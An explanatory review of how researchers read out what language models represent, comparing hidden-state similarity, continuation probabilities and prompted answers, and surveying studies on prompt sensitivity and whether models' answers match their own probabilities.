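# Reading out what a language model represents without prompts or fine-tuning

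## What is read out, and what counts as prompt-free?

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Researchers often want to know how such a model represents a particular sentence, for example whether it treats two differently worded sentences as meaning the same thing. They can ask the model in words, or they can feed in the sentence by itself and examine what the model computes from it. Either kind of procedure is a *readout*, a way to turn the model's processing of a text into something a person can inspect or compare.

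### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model receives "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, and the rest of its vocabulary the remainder. To write text, a program picks the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Most language models now in use work left to right in this way and are called *autoregressive*. The same process also answers questions. Jurafsky and Martin explain that an answer is a probable continuation of a question, because training text contains many questions followed by answers. Later training on instructions and replies makes an answer even more probable.

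A language model turns text into probabilities for the next token through a stack of layers. The small version of GPT-2, an open model from 2019 that researchers still use, has twelve. Each layer computes one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. These vectors are the model's hidden states. If each word and the full stop count as one token, "The dog ate the bone." has six tokens, so twelve layers produce 72 hidden states. In the seven models that McCoy, Soulos and colleagues studied in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), each hidden state contains between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from only one of the 72 hidden states, the last layer's vector for the last token (*Think before you speak*, 2023).

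None of the 72 vectors is designated to represent the whole sentence. Some older models do have such a vector: BERT, an encoder from 2018, uses context from both directions and adds a special token whose vector serves as a summary of the whole input. Developers also train sentence encoders to return a single vector. In an autoregressive model, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "dog" is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention a bone or a postman. Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* that such models build no explicit representation of a sentence, and that the information is spread across layers and attention heads (the components that move information between positions).

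The closing full stop is the nearest thing to a sentence slot, because it is the first position where the whole sentence is available. McCoy and colleagues trained separate small networks to rebuild a sentence from the full stop's vector alone. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet." the networks succeeded every time, at all five layers tested in each of the seven models. For more complex ones, they usually rebuilt more than half of the sentences word for word. The vector therefore holds much of the sentence. But the model is trained to predict the next token, and *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) notes that nothing in this training makes the last token's vector a summary.

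### Three things called a representation

People use the phrase "the model's representation" of a sentence to mean at least three different things, and each gives its own similarity score for a pair such as "The dog ate the bone." and "The puppy chewed the bone."

The hidden states are the most literal candidate for what is read out. To compare two sentences, a researcher runs the model on each one separately, picks a layer and a position (or averages over positions), and measures the angle between the two resulting vectors. A small angle means high similarity. The score depends on which vectors the researcher picks, and nothing in the model determines that choice.

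A model also assigns probabilities to continuations of a text, such as "Then it fell asleep." after the dog sentence or the puppy sentence. If continuations in general are about equally likely after both sentences, the two are interchangeable for the model's predictions. The average gap between the two sets of probabilities is a distance between the sentences. This idea has a long history in linguistics as the distributional hypothesis, the hypothesis that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. For example, "hard" and "difficult" both appear next to "hills" and "decisions".

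A researcher can also prompt the model by putting both sentences into one text, adding "How similar are these, from 0 to 5?", and reading off the number it outputs. This answer is also a continuation, but of a text that contains both sentences and a question about their similarity. The number therefore depends on what the model has learned about questions and ratings as well as on the two sentences.

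Good performance in one of these senses does not guarantee good performance in another. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes two language models built mainly for Romanian, with 160 million and 560 million parameters. The larger model predicts text better, but the smaller one did better when the developers used the models' raw vectors to find a text's correct partner among 48 candidates. It succeeded about 29.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the larger model. Two models and one task are weak evidence for any general rule, but they do show that predictive skill and the geometry of hidden states are not the same quantity.

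### Measuring similarity

The usual score for comparing two vectors is *cosine similarity*, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths.

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In an invented example with very short vectors, the dog sentence has (2, 1, 2) and the puppy sentence has (1, 2, 2). The products of the matching entries add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and both vectors have length 3, so the cosine is 8/(3 × 3) = 8/9, or about 0.89.

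Whether 0.89 is high depends on the model. *ChEmbed* (2025) reports that the average cosine between chemistry passages was 0.570 in one embedding model (a model that turns texts into vectors for search and comparison) and 0.030 in the same model after further training. A cosine of 0.5 would have been slightly below average before that training and far above it afterwards, so researchers mostly compare how scores are ordered. *Spearman's rank correlation* replaces each score with its rank and measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

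Benchmarks of *semantic textual similarity* (STS) consist of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. A readout's result is the rank correlation between its scores and the human ratings. Liu and colleagues multiply this correlation by 100, so a result of 65 means that the readout orders the pairs somewhat as people do. Because STS measures agreement with people, a faithful readout of a model organised very differently from a person would score badly.

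Researchers compare two representations of the same model with *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience. For each representation, they build a table with the items along both sides and the dissimilarity of two items in each cell. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the basic form as square and symmetric with zeros down the diagonal, so only the cells on one side of the diagonal are needed. Researchers then correlate the two tables. *Representational geometry* explains that RSA is attractive because it doesn't require working out which unit in one system corresponds to which in the other. A hidden state with thousands of entries and a rating from 0 to 5 have no units in common, but researchers can build a table from either.

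To show the arithmetic, we add a third sentence, "The bank raised its rates.", with the vector (2, −2, 1). Its cosine is 4/9 with the dog sentence and 0 with the puppy sentence. The other columns below are invented too.

| Pair | Hidden states (1 − cosine) | Continuations (average gap in log score) | Prompted answers (5 − rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, puppy | 0.11 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Dog, bank | 0.56 | 1.3 | 4 |
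| Puppy, bank | 1.00 | 1.7 | 3 |

Hidden states rank the pairs 1, 2, 3 from most to least alike, and prompted answers rank them 1, 3, 2. The differences in rank are 0, −1 and 1, and their squares sum to 2. Spearman's formula for n pairs is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)), so the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Hidden states and continuations give the same order, so their correlation is 1. These correlations mean very little with three pairs, because only four values are possible. Real studies use far larger tables. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) used RSA to compare hidden states with models' answers over a vocabulary of 5,000 words, which makes about 12.5 million pairs.

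### Where prompt-free begins and ends

A readout is *prompt-free* if the model's input is only the text under study, with no added instruction, question or template. A "training-free" method leaves the model unaltered but may still add a prompt. *ReverseEOL* (2026) obtains training-free text embeddings this way, as does PromptEOL, a widely used technique that puts a sentence in a template that prompts the model for its meaning in one word, then takes the hidden state at the end of the template.

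The distinction matters because added words change the vectors. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (2025), Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy put texts into 25 templates, which included relevant questions, irrelevant questions and strings of random words, and also ran the texts without a template. They then trained simple classifiers on the vectors for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. On the toxicity and film-review data, nearly any addition, even random words, improved the results with BERT, while additions worsened them with GPT-2, the only autoregressive model of the three tested. Across tasks and models, they found no consistent link between a prompt's relevance and the quality of the vectors. These models are small and old, and the study mostly used averages of token vectors, which may behave differently from vectors at single positions. Still, the results don't support the idea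 that a well-chosen prompt simply uncovers what was already there.

The definition of prompt-free has borderline cases, the mildest of which is an added full stop. Liu and colleagues call their continuation method prompt-free, yet they append a full stop to any text that lacks closing punctuation. They have a good reason. Without a full stop, a model may continue the sentence "The dog ate the bone", whereas with one it starts a new sentence with a capital letter, so two texts with the same meaning can look far apart if only one ends in a full stop. But the added full stop has a large effect, raising the average STS score from 60.1 to 65.7 for Falcon-7B, an open model, and from 41.8 to 49.3 for GPT-2.

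Full stops can also affect a model's computation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer logic questions and then set chosen hidden states to zero. In GPT-2, the vectors of full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for correct answers at five of the twelve layers. The same was true at one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and at none in Google's Gemma. Adding a full stop does not pose a question about the sentence, so the readout can reasonably still be called prompt-free, provided the researcher reports the added stop and the result without it.

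Chat templates are harder to count as prompt-free. Developers train chat models on text in which special markers separate the user's message from the reply, and researchers often keep this format, as Liu and colleagues do for LLaVA, a model that accepts images as well as text. Wrapping a sentence in these markers puts the model at the start of a reply, so the probabilities that follow describe responses to the sentence rather than continuations of it. On the strict definition, the markers are a template and the readout is no longer prompt-free. Leaving them out also has a drawback, because the chat model then receives text in a form its later training did not use.

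A probe is a small classifier or network trained to predict something from the hidden states of a frozen language model. The readout is prompt-free if the model receives only the text itself, but it still depends on a trained component. A probe's success shows that the information can be recovered from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their sentence-rebuilding networks, and it led them to run further experiments on one of the models itself.

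### Why an embedding model is a different object

Many of the best embedding models began as autoregressive language models. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers convert them. They remove the part that produces next-token probabilities, pool the final layer's hidden states into one vector, and apply *contrastive training*, which pulls the vectors of similar texts together and pushes others apart. The resulting model no longer predicts text, and training has adjusted its weights to fit a collection of similar pairs. The cosine between the dog and puppy sentences in such a model therefore partly reflects what counted as similar in that collection, not just how the original language model represented the sentences.

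Converting language models into embedding models can also hide differences between the original models. Chan and colleagues gave the same contrastive training to matched pairs of models, in which one model had received extra reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The resulting embedding models had almost identical benchmark scores (51.25 and 51.27 for one pair on a multilingual test). In the pair they followed through training, the overall arrangement of the vectors converged within about the first 200 of 781 steps, although the models still differed in which texts were nearest neighbours. When the second model had received supervised fine-tuning instead, the embedding models ended twelve points apart on the multilingual test. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small set of weights added to frozen models, where contrastive training of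 the added weights generally outweighed the earlier concept training that the paper set out to study.

Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, compared 25 embedding models with six base language models and found that the main directions along which the vectors vary shifted more from layer to layer in the embedding models. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of training because it did not pair the same models before and after training. It is still another reason not to assume that findings about one kind of model apply to the other.

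### Three complaints about prompting

Liu and colleagues present their prompt-free method as a way to avoid three faults they see in prompting. They support their claims about these faults more with argument than with tests.

One objection to prompts is that answers depend heavily on their wording and language. The evidence offered is a new run of PromptEOL on LLaMA-13B, which reached an average STS result of 65.6, against a published 71.9 for OPT-13B, another open model of about the same size. This shows that the template works less well on one model than on another. A direct test of wording would keep the model fixed and reword the prompt.

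They also hold that an answer may not reflect how the model interprets the sentence. For example, the model may call two sentences similar without representing them alike. This is their most serious objection, though they state it only as a possibility. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, share this worry about models trained to give acceptable replies. They cite work in which GPT-4, asked to choose between two names for a series of words, often linked "Julia" with home and wedding and "Ben" with management and salary, yet answered cautiously when asked outright whether women are poor managers. Both results are prompted answers, so they show that two ways of asking disagree but provide no direct evidence about hidden states. Testing the objection also requires deciding what the answer should match, because hidden states and dispositions to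 continue a text are both internal in some sense and may disagree with each other.

The remaining complaint is that prompting supplies no structured space in which sentences have positions, distances and ways of combining. This is true of a single answer, but many answers together can supply distances. An experimenter can ask about every pair and build a map from the ratings, as psychologists have long done with people. Ku and colleagues describe such maps, made from language models' answers, that reproduce the colour wheel and the similarity of musical notes an octave apart. Answers do not so readily supply operations on meanings, such as a test of whether one sentence's meaning contains another's, which Liu and colleagues say their continuation scores make possible.

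## How far do prompted answers depend on wording and task?

Researchers have often tested directly whether prompted answers depend on wording, but few of these tests concern similarity. A question about the dog, puppy and bank sentences can change in four ways.

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | How similar are the dog and puppy sentences, from 0 to 5? | From 0 to 5, how close in meaning are the dog and puppy sentences? |
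| Formatting | Sentence 1: … Answer: | SENTENCE A - … ANSWER - |
| Order of options | Which is closer to the dog sentence, (A) puppy or (B) bank? | Which is closer to the dog sentence, (A) bank or (B) puppy? |
| Task | Rate the dog and puppy sentences from 0 to 5. | List the features of each sentence, so that we can count the shared ones. |

Changing a prompt's wording, format or order doesn't change the request, so the answer should stay the same. Changing the task calls for a different kind of response, but the similarities a researcher calculates from the responses should still agree across tasks if all the responses draw on one arrangement of meanings.

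### Rewording the question

A model that samples its words can give different answers to the same prompt, so a test of rewording has to subtract this noise. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did this for 25 models that graded other texts. Each model graded an item under two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and then graded it again under the same instructions. The effect of rewording is the rate of agreement between wordings minus the rate between repeats.

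Let p_k be the probability of answer k under one wording and q_k its probability under the other. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability Σ p_k q_k, and two runs with the same wording agree with probability Σ p_k² or Σ q_k². The expected effect is therefore

Σ p_k q_k − ½(Σ p_k² + Σ q_k²) = −½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

Suppose one wording yields a rating of 4 in 90% of runs and 3 in the rest, while another yields 4 in 60% and 3 in 40%. Two runs then agree 58% of the time if their wordings differ and 67% of the time, on average, if they share a wording, so rewording lowers agreement by nine percentage points. This difference is zero only if both wordings produce the same probabilities. Rewording will therefore almost always lower agreement somewhat, and the size of the drop is what matters.

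The effect of rewording a prompt depends heavily on the kind of answer requested. When language models rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, rewording lowered the agreement between a model's repeated ratings by an average of 18.1 percentage points. Claude Haiku repeated its rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt stayed the same and 79.2% of the time when the wording changed. The average drop was 5.7 points for yes-or-no questions about facts, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages.

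Of these tasks, rating coherence is the closest to rating similarity from 0 to 5, so the result suggests that similarity ratings also depend on wording. The problem is less serious because most disagreements were by a single point. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the scale into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss from rewording fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. One-point changes still matter in a similarity study, because with only six possible ratings many pairs tie, and a one-point change can move a pair above or below all the others that shared its rating. Nobody independent checked that the paired instructions ask for the same judgment.

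A change of wording does less harm if it shifts all scores together, because the models' ranking stays the same. *AlienBench* (2026) tests a very different task, in which models imagine a creature from another planet and are scored on its structural novelty. Across six wordings of the request, Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97. The models' ranking also changed, with a median rank correlation of 0.75 between pairs of wordings and a minimum of 0.58. Part of this variation is due to chance, because each model produced only ten responses per rewording.

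### Formatting and answer labels

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested how much accuracy on 53 tasks changes when only formatting details such as colons, spaces, capitals and numbering vary. With ten random formats per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, but the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. In one example, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

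Newer models do better, but their answers still depend on such details. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table gives the largest drop in accuracy within each group of changes, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | Llama 3.1 8B |
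|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions hurt models' performance surprisingly little, except for GPT-5. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

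Average accuracy can also hide answers that flip in both directions. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variation in correctness into a part due to the questions and a part due to the prompts. If a model gets one question right in every version and another wrong in every version, all the variation is due to the questions, whereas if it gets half the versions of each question right, all of it is due to the prompts. The prompts' share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each prompt ran only once, so they include random variation between runs.

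Even the choice of answer words affects accuracy. In *FreeRet*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked models that accept both text and images whether a search result matched a query. Accuracy was 5.0% lower with the answers "Right" and "Wrong" than with "True" and "False", although the two pairs mean the same thing here. They call this a framing effect, after the finding in psychology that people judge equivalent choices differently depending on how they are presented.

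To look for a cause, Zhu and colleagues had the model choose between the labels with no query or search result in the prompt. It clearly favoured one label in "Yes/No" and "Right/Wrong" but split more evenly between "True" and "False". Accuracy was lower for pairs with greater bias. The researchers suggest that the bias comes from other uses of these words in the training text, such as "yes" as politeness and "wrong" as a moral judgment. This is plausible, but three pairs of labels are limited evidence. The benchmark measures how often the right result ranks first, and a fixed preference for one word would shift all the scores in the same direction and largely preserve their order. The labels therefore probably affect more than the model's general readiness to say yes.

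The remedy was a multiple-choice question with the options "A. Yes, the candidate fully matches the query" and "B. No, the candidate does not match". It beat plain "Yes/No" by 8.4%. The new version also spells out what counts as a match, so the neutral labels A and B may not explain the whole improvement.

### The order of the options

Models that compare two texts can favour one position. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite earlier work on twelve judges, in which this preference was strongest when the two candidates were close in quality. In a similarity study, position would then decide the close triplets, where careful measurement matters most. However, the average preference seems small in recent models. Bellibatlu and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, and the median share of answers naming the first option was 51.8% for passages and 50.4% for responses. Some individual answers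 may still have flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out.

Order can also affect the similarity rating of a single pair. This happens with people too, so their ratings are not a neutral standard. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati, people gave higher similarity ratings when the less prominent country came first, as in "North Korea is similar to China". *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (Uprety, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 21 pairs of countries and eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. Each model was tested with three wordings and four levels of sampling randomness, for 96 settings in all.

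All the models changed some ratings when the countries swapped places. But by the paper's count, only nine settings showed a significant shift in the human direction that also disappeared when one prompt contained both orders. At the paper's 5% threshold, chance would produce about five significant shifts. For GPT-4, the effect appeared with one wording at one level of randomness. The study gives stronger evidence that wording, order and sampling interact than that these models share the human bias. Any real effect of order would also complicate a comparison with hidden states, because the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order.

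### Rating, choosing and listing features

The most direct evidence about the type of task comes from an early study, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023). It used three tasks to estimate, for both people and GPT-3, how similar 30 concepts were to one another. Half of the concepts were tools and half were reptiles and amphibians.

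In the feature task, two concepts count as similar if they share many features. The human data came from an older study in which Dutch-speaking Belgians listed features and four raters checked every feature against every concept. GPT-3 produced 580 features and then answered a yes-or-no question for each of the 17,400 concept-feature pairs, such as whether alligators are ectothermic. It answered yes for 7,845 pairs, about ten times as many as its original lists contained.

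In the choosing task, 18 American participants saw a concept such as "shovel" and picked which of two others was closer to it in meaning. They made 3,600 choices, and GPT-3 received the same triplets. Researchers like this design because it avoids numerical scales, which people use differently (*Cat, Rat, Meow*, 2025). In the rating task, ten other Americans rated all 435 possible pairs from 1 to 7, and GPT-3 did the same.

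Suresh and colleagues turned each set of answers into a three-dimensional map of the 30 concepts. They compared maps using the squared Procrustes correlation, which measures how much of the variation in distances two maps share after one is shifted, rotated and resized to fit the other as closely as possible.

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
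| Choices and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

People's maps agreed well even though the data came from two countries and two languages, but GPT-3's ratings disagreed with both of its other maps. Suresh and colleagues conclude that language models may lack the stable "core" of concepts that seems to underlie human answers. They point out that these models compute each word's vector from the surrounding text, so a new instruction may reorganise the concepts themselves.

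A narrower explanation is also possible, because the problem is mostly in GPT-3's ratings. Its features and choices shared 72% of their variance, the same as the lowest figure for people. Its feature map accounted for 89% of the variance in the human ratings, while its own ratings accounted for only 51%. GPT-3's answers about features therefore contained most of the information needed for human-like ratings, but its ratings didn't reflect it. Ku and colleagues describe this as the difference between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, which also depends on how the question is phrased and on the evaluation method.

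The study also compared GPT-3's answers with vectors from its hidden units. The feature map shared 66% of its variance with the map from these vectors, while the maps from choices and ratings shared at most about half of theirs. How well GPT-3's answers matched its internal vectors therefore depended on the task, and a researcher who had used only ratings would have reported a poorer match than one who had used only features.

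Two open models from Google, FLAN-T5 XXL and FLAN-UL2, also did the choosing and rating tasks. Both picked "alligator" over "spanner" as closer to "shovel", and FLAN-T5 XXL's ratings did not reliably separate tools from animals. Having models reason step by step before answering made their maps more human-like, but it improved the agreement between tasks for only some models.

Some features of the design raise the human figures. Tools and reptiles are so different that any two maps which separate them will share a good deal of variance. The human maps also pool many people's answers, which removes noise, and the paper reports no similar pooling for GPT-3's ratings. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites the result as a fundamental difference between people and language models, but 30 concepts and models from 2022 and 2023 are limited evidence for such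 a broad claim. Repeating the study with current models and several answers per pair would show how much of the gap remains.

### How much of the variation can be explained away?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rigid scoring exaggerates how much answers depend on a prompt's wording. It tested seven models with twelve prompt templates per benchmark and scored the results in two ways. The traditional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the answer options, and the alternative has another language model decide whether the reply means the same as the correct answer. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation across templates of 28 points under the traditional method and 0.5 under the alternative. The average rank correlation between templates, which measures how consistently they ordered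 four open models, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

This is strong evidence against the largest spreads reported in earlier work, including many that Sclar and colleagues measured by comparing option probabilities. But wording still has some effect. On a harder set of questions, the same correlation rose only to 0.50, and when people checked a sample of replies, correctness varied across the twelve templates for 27% of questions. The argument is also weak for similarity ratings, because a lenient scorer can treat "the first option" and "A" as the same answer but can't treat a 3 and a 4 as the same rating.

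The evidence is mixed for another reply, that larger models are steadier. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, the average drop fell from 11.5 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 5.7 for the version with 70 billion. For the Qwen models, it was 4.6 points at 4 billion parameters, 6.6 at 8 billion and 3.6 at 32 billion. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size among three Qwen judges. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an older result in which variation across prompts rose slightly with size in the chat versions of Llama 2. Size seems to help more reliably with clumsy formatting than with rewording.

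The most practical remedy is to put the question in several ways and average the answers. Suppose a rating's error has standard deviation s for a single wording, and the errors of any two wordings have correlation r. The average over n wordings then has an error variance of

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If s = 0.6 and the errors are unrelated, averaging nine wordings reduces the standard deviation to 0.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to about 0.45, and adding more wordings cannot bring it below 0.42. Averaging therefore reduces errors specific to one wording but keeps any bias the wordings share. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a similar limit for panels of models used as judges, where nine judges provided about as much independent information as two.

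A fixed correction for each wording can't replace averaging over wordings. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that the effect of a prompt's format on a judge depends on which model is judging and which is being judged. On hard questions, even the direction of the effect depends on this pairing. Averaging over tasks is more doubtful than averaging over wordings because it mixes different kinds of response. For example, averaging a map of GPT-3's choices with a map of its ratings would produce a map that describes neither.

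### Why stable answers are not enough

A model that rates the dog and puppy sentences 4 under every wording, format and order gives a reliable answer, meaning that the measurement repeats. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats reliability as separate from agreement with human ratings. Reliability is also separate from agreement with the model's internal states. For example, a model that rated every pair of sentences 4 would be perfectly reliable, but its ratings would give no information about any pair.

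Liu and colleagues raise a more realistic objection, that a model may call two sentences similar without representing them alike. It could give consistent, reasonable ratings just because its training text contains many statements that puppies are dogs. Detecting this requires a separate measurement of how the model represents each sentence by itself, because every rewording of the question still asks for a rating.

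Answers that change with the wording are also ambiguous, because a model may represent the two sentences the same way every time but use the rating scale differently under each wording. GPT-3's poor ratings and good feature answers would fit that pattern.

Stable answers can even hide changes inside the model. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of ten equivalent formats a prompt had used, based on LLaMA-2-7B's last-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt. It was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks they analysed, so prompts with the same meaning left the model in clearly different states, whether or not its answer changed. The printed answer keeps very little of this state. If one wording gives "4" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.51, a program that always picks the most probable token prints "4" both times.

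## Do prompted answers agree with the probabilities a model assigns?

Checking a prompted answer requires a second measurement of the same thing. Similarity has no obvious second measurement, because no number inside a model is labelled as the similarity of two sentences. A preference between two sentences is easier to check. A researcher can calculate which sentence the model assigns a higher probability, and then ask the model which is better. The calculation is a *direct measurement*, and the question is a *metalinguistic prompt*, which asks a model to judge language. Most studies that compare the two have tested grammar.

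### Two measurements of one preference

A grammatical *minimal pair* consists of two sentences that differ in one small respect, which makes one of them ungrammatical. An example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk." and the same sentence with "is". The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its successive tokens. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

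log P(S) = Σ log p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The direct preference for sentence S₁ over sentence S₂ is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Both sentences begin with "The keys to the cabinet", so the probability of those words cancels out when the sentences are compared. The comparison depends only on the probabilities of "are" and "is" after those words, and of the words that follow the verb. It works even if the model has not learned the word "grammatical".

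The prompted version asks "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", labels the sentences 1 and 2, and compares the probabilities of the two labels as the answer. Because models may favour one label, researchers ask again with the sentences swapped. If prompt p₁ lists S₁ first and prompt p₂ lists S₂ first, the prompted preference for S₁ is

ΔMeta = ½ [(log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂))]

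Suppose the first bracket is 3 and the second is −1. The model then answers "1" both times, so its two printed answers contradict each other. Averaging the brackets cancels the preference for the label "1" and leaves 1, a mild preference for S₁. In both formulas, the sign shows which sentence the model prefers and the size shows how strongly.

### A graded series of prompts

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) measured the probability of the right next word directly and with three kinds of prompt. The table adapts their comparison to the dog sentence, where the right word is "bone".

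| Method | Input to the model |
|---|---|
| Direct | The dog ate the |
| Simple question | Which word is likeliest to come next? The dog ate the |
| Instruction | You are a writing assistant. Tell me the likeliest next word: The dog ate the |
| Complex question | Here is the start of a sentence: The dog ate the… What is the best next word? Answer: |

The study used four tasks, each further from ordinary word prediction than the last. The models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose between two last words ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judged single sentences as good or bad English, and picked the better sentence of a minimal pair. Three of the six models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, and the other three were versions of Google's Flan-T5 with 80 million to 3 billion parameters.

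The correlation between prompted and direct scores generally weakened as either the prompt or the task moved further from plain word prediction. This is partly a result of the design, because the input for the simple question still ends with "The dog ate the", so "bone" remains probable even if the question has no effect. Close agreement on that prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can report its own probabilities.

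Direct measurement was also at least as accurate as prompting in nearly every comparison. Hu and Levy therefore argue that a model's failure on a metalinguistic prompt doesn't show that it lacks the grammatical rule. They suggest treating string probabilities as the model's competence and prompted answers as its performance.

The evidence has two weak points. Half of the models Hu and Levy tested were versions of Flan-T5, which Google first trained to fill gaps in text rather than continue it from left to right, so they had to approximate a sentence's probability for these models by hiding one word at a time. In a small test in Chinese, GPT-3.5 chose the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time when prompted, compared with 60% when they measured the probabilities directly. They suggest that a model tuned mainly for English scores a Chinese sentence better when other Chinese text comes before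 it.

### Why smaller models do worse when prompted

A child can fail a reasoning test because the question is confusing. Developmental psychologists call such extra difficulties *task demands*. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applied this idea to 13 base models (models not later trained on instructions) with 1 to 70 billion parameters. If prompts add task demands, the gap between direct and prompted scores should be widest in the least capable models.

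The gap shrank as models grew, both for predicting the last word of a passage and for choosing the grammatical sentence. The result for grammar was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and two of the five model families showed little change with size because their prompted answers stayed close to chance. A second test used one 7-billion-parameter model at ten stages of its training. Its direct score for word prediction levelled off early, while its prompted score kept improving. This is good evidence that learning to predict words is partly separate from learning to answer questions about them.

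Task demands can therefore explain much of the mismatch in small models. If they explained all of it, prompted answers and probabilities would agree closely in models that answer such questions well.

### Accurate answers that still disagree

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this with the two formulas above on 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, ranging from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. The grammar experiment used 1,048 minimal pairs and eight prompts. Some prompts asked which sentence was grammatical or acceptable, and others asked which one the model would be more likely to produce.

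Most models were accurate by both methods, yet the methods agreed only weakly. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two accurate methods would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was around 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the chance level. If both methods were right on 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and a kappa of 0.25 would mean that they agreed on 86.5%. Even with this much overall agreement, when one method picked the wrong sentence, the other would pick the same wrong sentence only about a third of the time.

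The strengths of the preferences also matched poorly. Song and colleagues correlated ΔMeta with ΔDirect over 294 contested pairs, excluding the easy ones on which almost all models gave the same answer. The correlation within a single model never exceeded 0.25 on these pairs, though excluding easy items tends to lower a correlation. The OLMo models' average correlation was about 0.14 on the contested pairs and 0.36 on all pairs.

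Judging grammar may be an unusually demanding kind of self-report, so a second experiment used word prediction. Each item offered two words to complete a text, and there were 1,000 items of each of four types. Sentences from Wikipedia and from recent news had a correct ending, and nearly all models chose it under both methods. Nonsense sentences and strings of random words had no correct ending, so the two methods could not agree on them simply by both being right, as they could on ordinary sentences.

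### The near-twin control

Even a strong correlation between a model's answers and its probabilities wouldn't prove that the answers come from those probabilities. Any model that has learned English will tend to assign "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and any model trained on text about grammar will tend to say that "are" is the better choice. *Privileged access* would require information about a model's own states that an outsider could not get from its input or from similar models.

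One test is whether model A's answers predict A's probabilities better than they predict model B's. A could pass merely because B had different training data, so B should be almost the same as A. OLMo has versions trained on the same data in different orders. Their probabilities match so closely that Song and colleagues found no significant difference between comparing a model with another of these versions and comparing it with itself.

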